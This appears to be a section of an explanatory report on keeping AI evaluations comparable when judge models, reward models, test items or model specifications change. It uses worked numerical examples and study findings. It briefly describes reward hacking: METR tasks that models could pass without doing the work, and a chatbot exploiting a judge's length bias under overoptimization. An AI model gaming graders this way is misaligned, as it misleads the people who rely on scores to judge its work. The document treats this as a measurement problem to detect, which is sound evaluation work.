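Judge models change more often than most benchmarks. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026. The study asked earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Google's Gemini to review the same research papers. The later version of Opus accepted 52 percentage points fewer of its 183 papers than the earlier one, and the later version of Gemini accepted 53 points fewer of its 60. Asking the same version again changed the verdict on at most 5 papers, so chance cannot explain the fall. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance, so about 95 of the 183 papers reviewed by Opus went from "accept" to "reject".

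*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when version 3.2 of the model Mistral-Small replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a set of proposals, 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. Choosing proposals at random would have changed about 70 percent. The new judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, so it barely distinguished between them. A lower acceptance threshold would correct for a judge that was simply stricter, but no conversion formula can recover differences that the new scores do not contain.

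A correction for one update may also be wrong for the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on student essays and found that all of them altered how severely the judge marked, in no consistent direction. Agreement with human marks rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Replacing a judge or a reward model

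A company that sees its chatbot's grades fall needs to know whether the chatbot or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) deliberately changes a judge that grades answers from 0 to 4. In one test, the researchers replaced the judge with a smaller model. In another, they kept the model but told it to be strict and to give the lower grade when unsure between two.

Grading stored answers again, as in the first section, separates the judge's effect from the chatbot's:

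change in grades for new answers = change in the chatbot + change in the judge

change in grades for stored answers = change in the judge

Before the old judge disappears, the company should therefore score the same stored answers with both judges, and score some of them twice with each to see how much grades vary by chance. It should also estimate the shift separately for each type of case. In this invented example, the grades run from 0 to 10:

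| Type of answer | Share of last year's answers | Old judge | New judge | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 60% | 8.0 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| Complaints | 30% | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Refusals | 10% | 6.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |

The average shift for last year's mix is −0.22. But if this year's mix is 40 percent refusals, 30 percent simple questions and 30 percent complaints, the average shift is +0.44. A company that used −0.22 for both years would correct this year's grades in the wrong direction.

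The overlap shows how the judges differ. To learn which is right, the company needs a set of stored answers with careful human ratings, kept hidden from anyone who trains the chatbot or the judge. If people give the refusals an average of 6.1, the new judge scores them too high. If they give the complaints 6.0, the old judge scored those too high, and the change is an improvement. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* similarly recommends checking any threshold against current human decisions each time the judge changes.

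If the new judge is better, the company can use it to grade the whole archive again. Statistical offices can rarely do this, because they cannot interview people about 2015 with a new questionnaire. The archive should include every type of answer, but the new grades may not cover all of them. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter prevented the judge from grading 3 of 1,498 items. Three missing grades hardly affect an average, but they would matter if all the blocked answers were about self-harm and the company wanted to know how the new judge grades such answers.

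For one test in its index, Artificial Analysis uses three judge models to check work against a list of criteria, and it always gives each criterion to the same judge. A difference between two chatbots' results on a criterion is therefore never due to different judges. But when the company replaces one of the three judges, about a third of the criteria will change judges at once.

Reward models need one more precaution. Raters usually compare two answers to the same question, and engineers train the model to give each answer a score r so that

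chance that raters prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Scores of 2.1 and 1.1 give answer A a 73 percent chance of being preferred to answer B, and so do scores of 7.3 and 6.3. As with pupils and test questions, only the difference matters, so a retrained reward model can have a different zero for every question put to the chatbot. Comparing its average score with the old model's is meaningless unless the two scales have been linked. Comparing the gaps between answers to the same question is safer, but those gaps can change too. If they are twice as large under the new model, the same training settings will push the chatbot harder towards high scores.

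### Training away from the overlap

The method assumes that the judges differ by the same amount on new answers as on stored ones. Training can make this false. Suppose the stored answers average 100 words and both judges give them the same average grade. The new judge adds half a point for every extra 100 words, and the old one does not. After months of training against the new judge, the chatbot's answers average 500 words. The new judge gives them 2 points more than the old one would, but the two judges' average grades for the stored answers still match. The company would credit the chatbot with an improvement that comes from the new judge's bias towards length.

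If the stored answers varied in length, the company could have noticed the bias by comparing the judges' grades at different lengths. It would still have had to guess whether the pattern continued at 500 words. The human ratings don't include any 500-word answers either.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how a score and true quality come apart, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then selected answers that a small model scored highly and checked what the gold model made of them. One way to do this is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This moves the answers away from the chatbot's original behaviour by a distance

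d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

which is 0.8 for the best of 4 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model. At first the gain is close to αd, so the small model is a good guide. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, while the small model's own scores keep rising. A company that measured the relation at the start and extended it in a straight line would expect twice the true gain at the best point. At d = α/β it would expect four times the highest gain that was ever available, when there was none at all. Freezing the small model, as in the previous section, would not prevent this.

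The gold model was only a stand-in for real raters, who might notice a decline earlier if the two models shared a bias. Developers still face the problem in practice. METR revised its tasks in 2026 partly because some were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could score well without doing the work as intended. METR now searches every set of results for such cases, and several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a horizon.

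A company can limit the damage by repeating the overlap between the two judges during training. Every few weeks it could score a sample of the chatbot's current answers with both judges and ask people to rate some of them. As in chain-linking, small errors can add up, so the fresh human ratings matter more than the comparisons between judges. Human standards can drift too, as they did in the surveys of supervisors in the first section. To check for this, the company could mix some old answers into the raters' work as anchor items, without telling them.

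### Leaked anchors

An anchor stops working if the people or models it tests have seen it before. Suppose that item C in the first table had leaked, and this year's pupils had memorised the answer. Its difficulty might appear to be −2.0 instead of 0.3, which would make its shift −3.0. The average of the three shifts would then be −1.4, and examiners would conclude that the pupils had improved more than twice as much as they had. The examiners could instead use the median shift, which is still −0.6, or drop item C because it disagrees with the others. Both methods fail once most of the anchors have leaked, because the unleaked item will then be the one that disagrees.

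It can be hard to tell whether test tasks have leaked into a model's training data. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50 percent horizons by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about improving AI software, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the cause is the estimate's heavy dependence on a few tasks rather than a leak. That is plausible, but the scores alone could not have ruled out a leak.

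Artificial Analysis has responded to the risk of leaks by giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which accounted for 45 percent of the total in version 4.3. A company's hidden answers need similar protection, and every use exposes them a little. If the judge runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier receives a copy of everything the judge grades. The company could send only part of the set each time, retire that part after a few uses, and bring in replacements that have already been used alongside the old ones for a period, as NAEP's analysts advised for new questions.

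### Written specifications

Companies also revise their written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", removed guidance for older models, and made "a few other small changes and copy edits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on 29 October.

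The notes do not itemise the small changes, but readers can find them by comparing two versions of the text word by word. OpenAI published the text on GitHub, a site that stores the history of files, and gave up its copyright so that anyone can reuse it.

Such a comparison is less useful for Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with a long text that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, and most sentences in the new text have no counterpart in the old one. Readers can learn more from Anthropic's explanation of why it changed its approach than from a list of edits, but the explanation doesn't show whether Claude would now answer a particular question differently.

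Even an exact record of the words leaves that open, because a model has to interpret them. To find out, a company could keep an archive that contains, for each version of its specification, the full text, the exact model, a set of test cases and the model's answers. It could then run the same cases in all four combinations of old and new text and model, as METR did with its tasks and software. In this invented example, the figures show how often the chatbot declines to answer a medical question:

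| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 20% | 26% |
| New text | 22% | 35% |

Someone who tested the new text only on the old model would report that the edit made little difference, since refusals rose by 2 percentage points. With the new model, the same edit raises them by 9 points. The total rise of 15 points can't be divided uniquely between the text and the model, but the company would know that the edited sentence has a much larger effect on the new model, and could reword it.

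This takes little compute if the chatbot reads the specification each time it answers. If the company uses the text in training instead, it has to train a separate model for each combination, which it might do only with small models. The old model also has to be available, so the company should run the new text on it before retiring it. METR could not retest some older models because they were no longer available.

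The test cases are anchor items and can leak like any others. OpenAI has published prompts it used to evaluate its models against the Model Spec, so outsiders can repeat the tests on each new version. But any developer can now train a model on those prompts, deliberately or by accident, so good results on them may be weak evidence of how the model answers other questions. A second, hidden set would test the model better, but outsiders could check the results only if the company let an independent organisation hold the set and run it.
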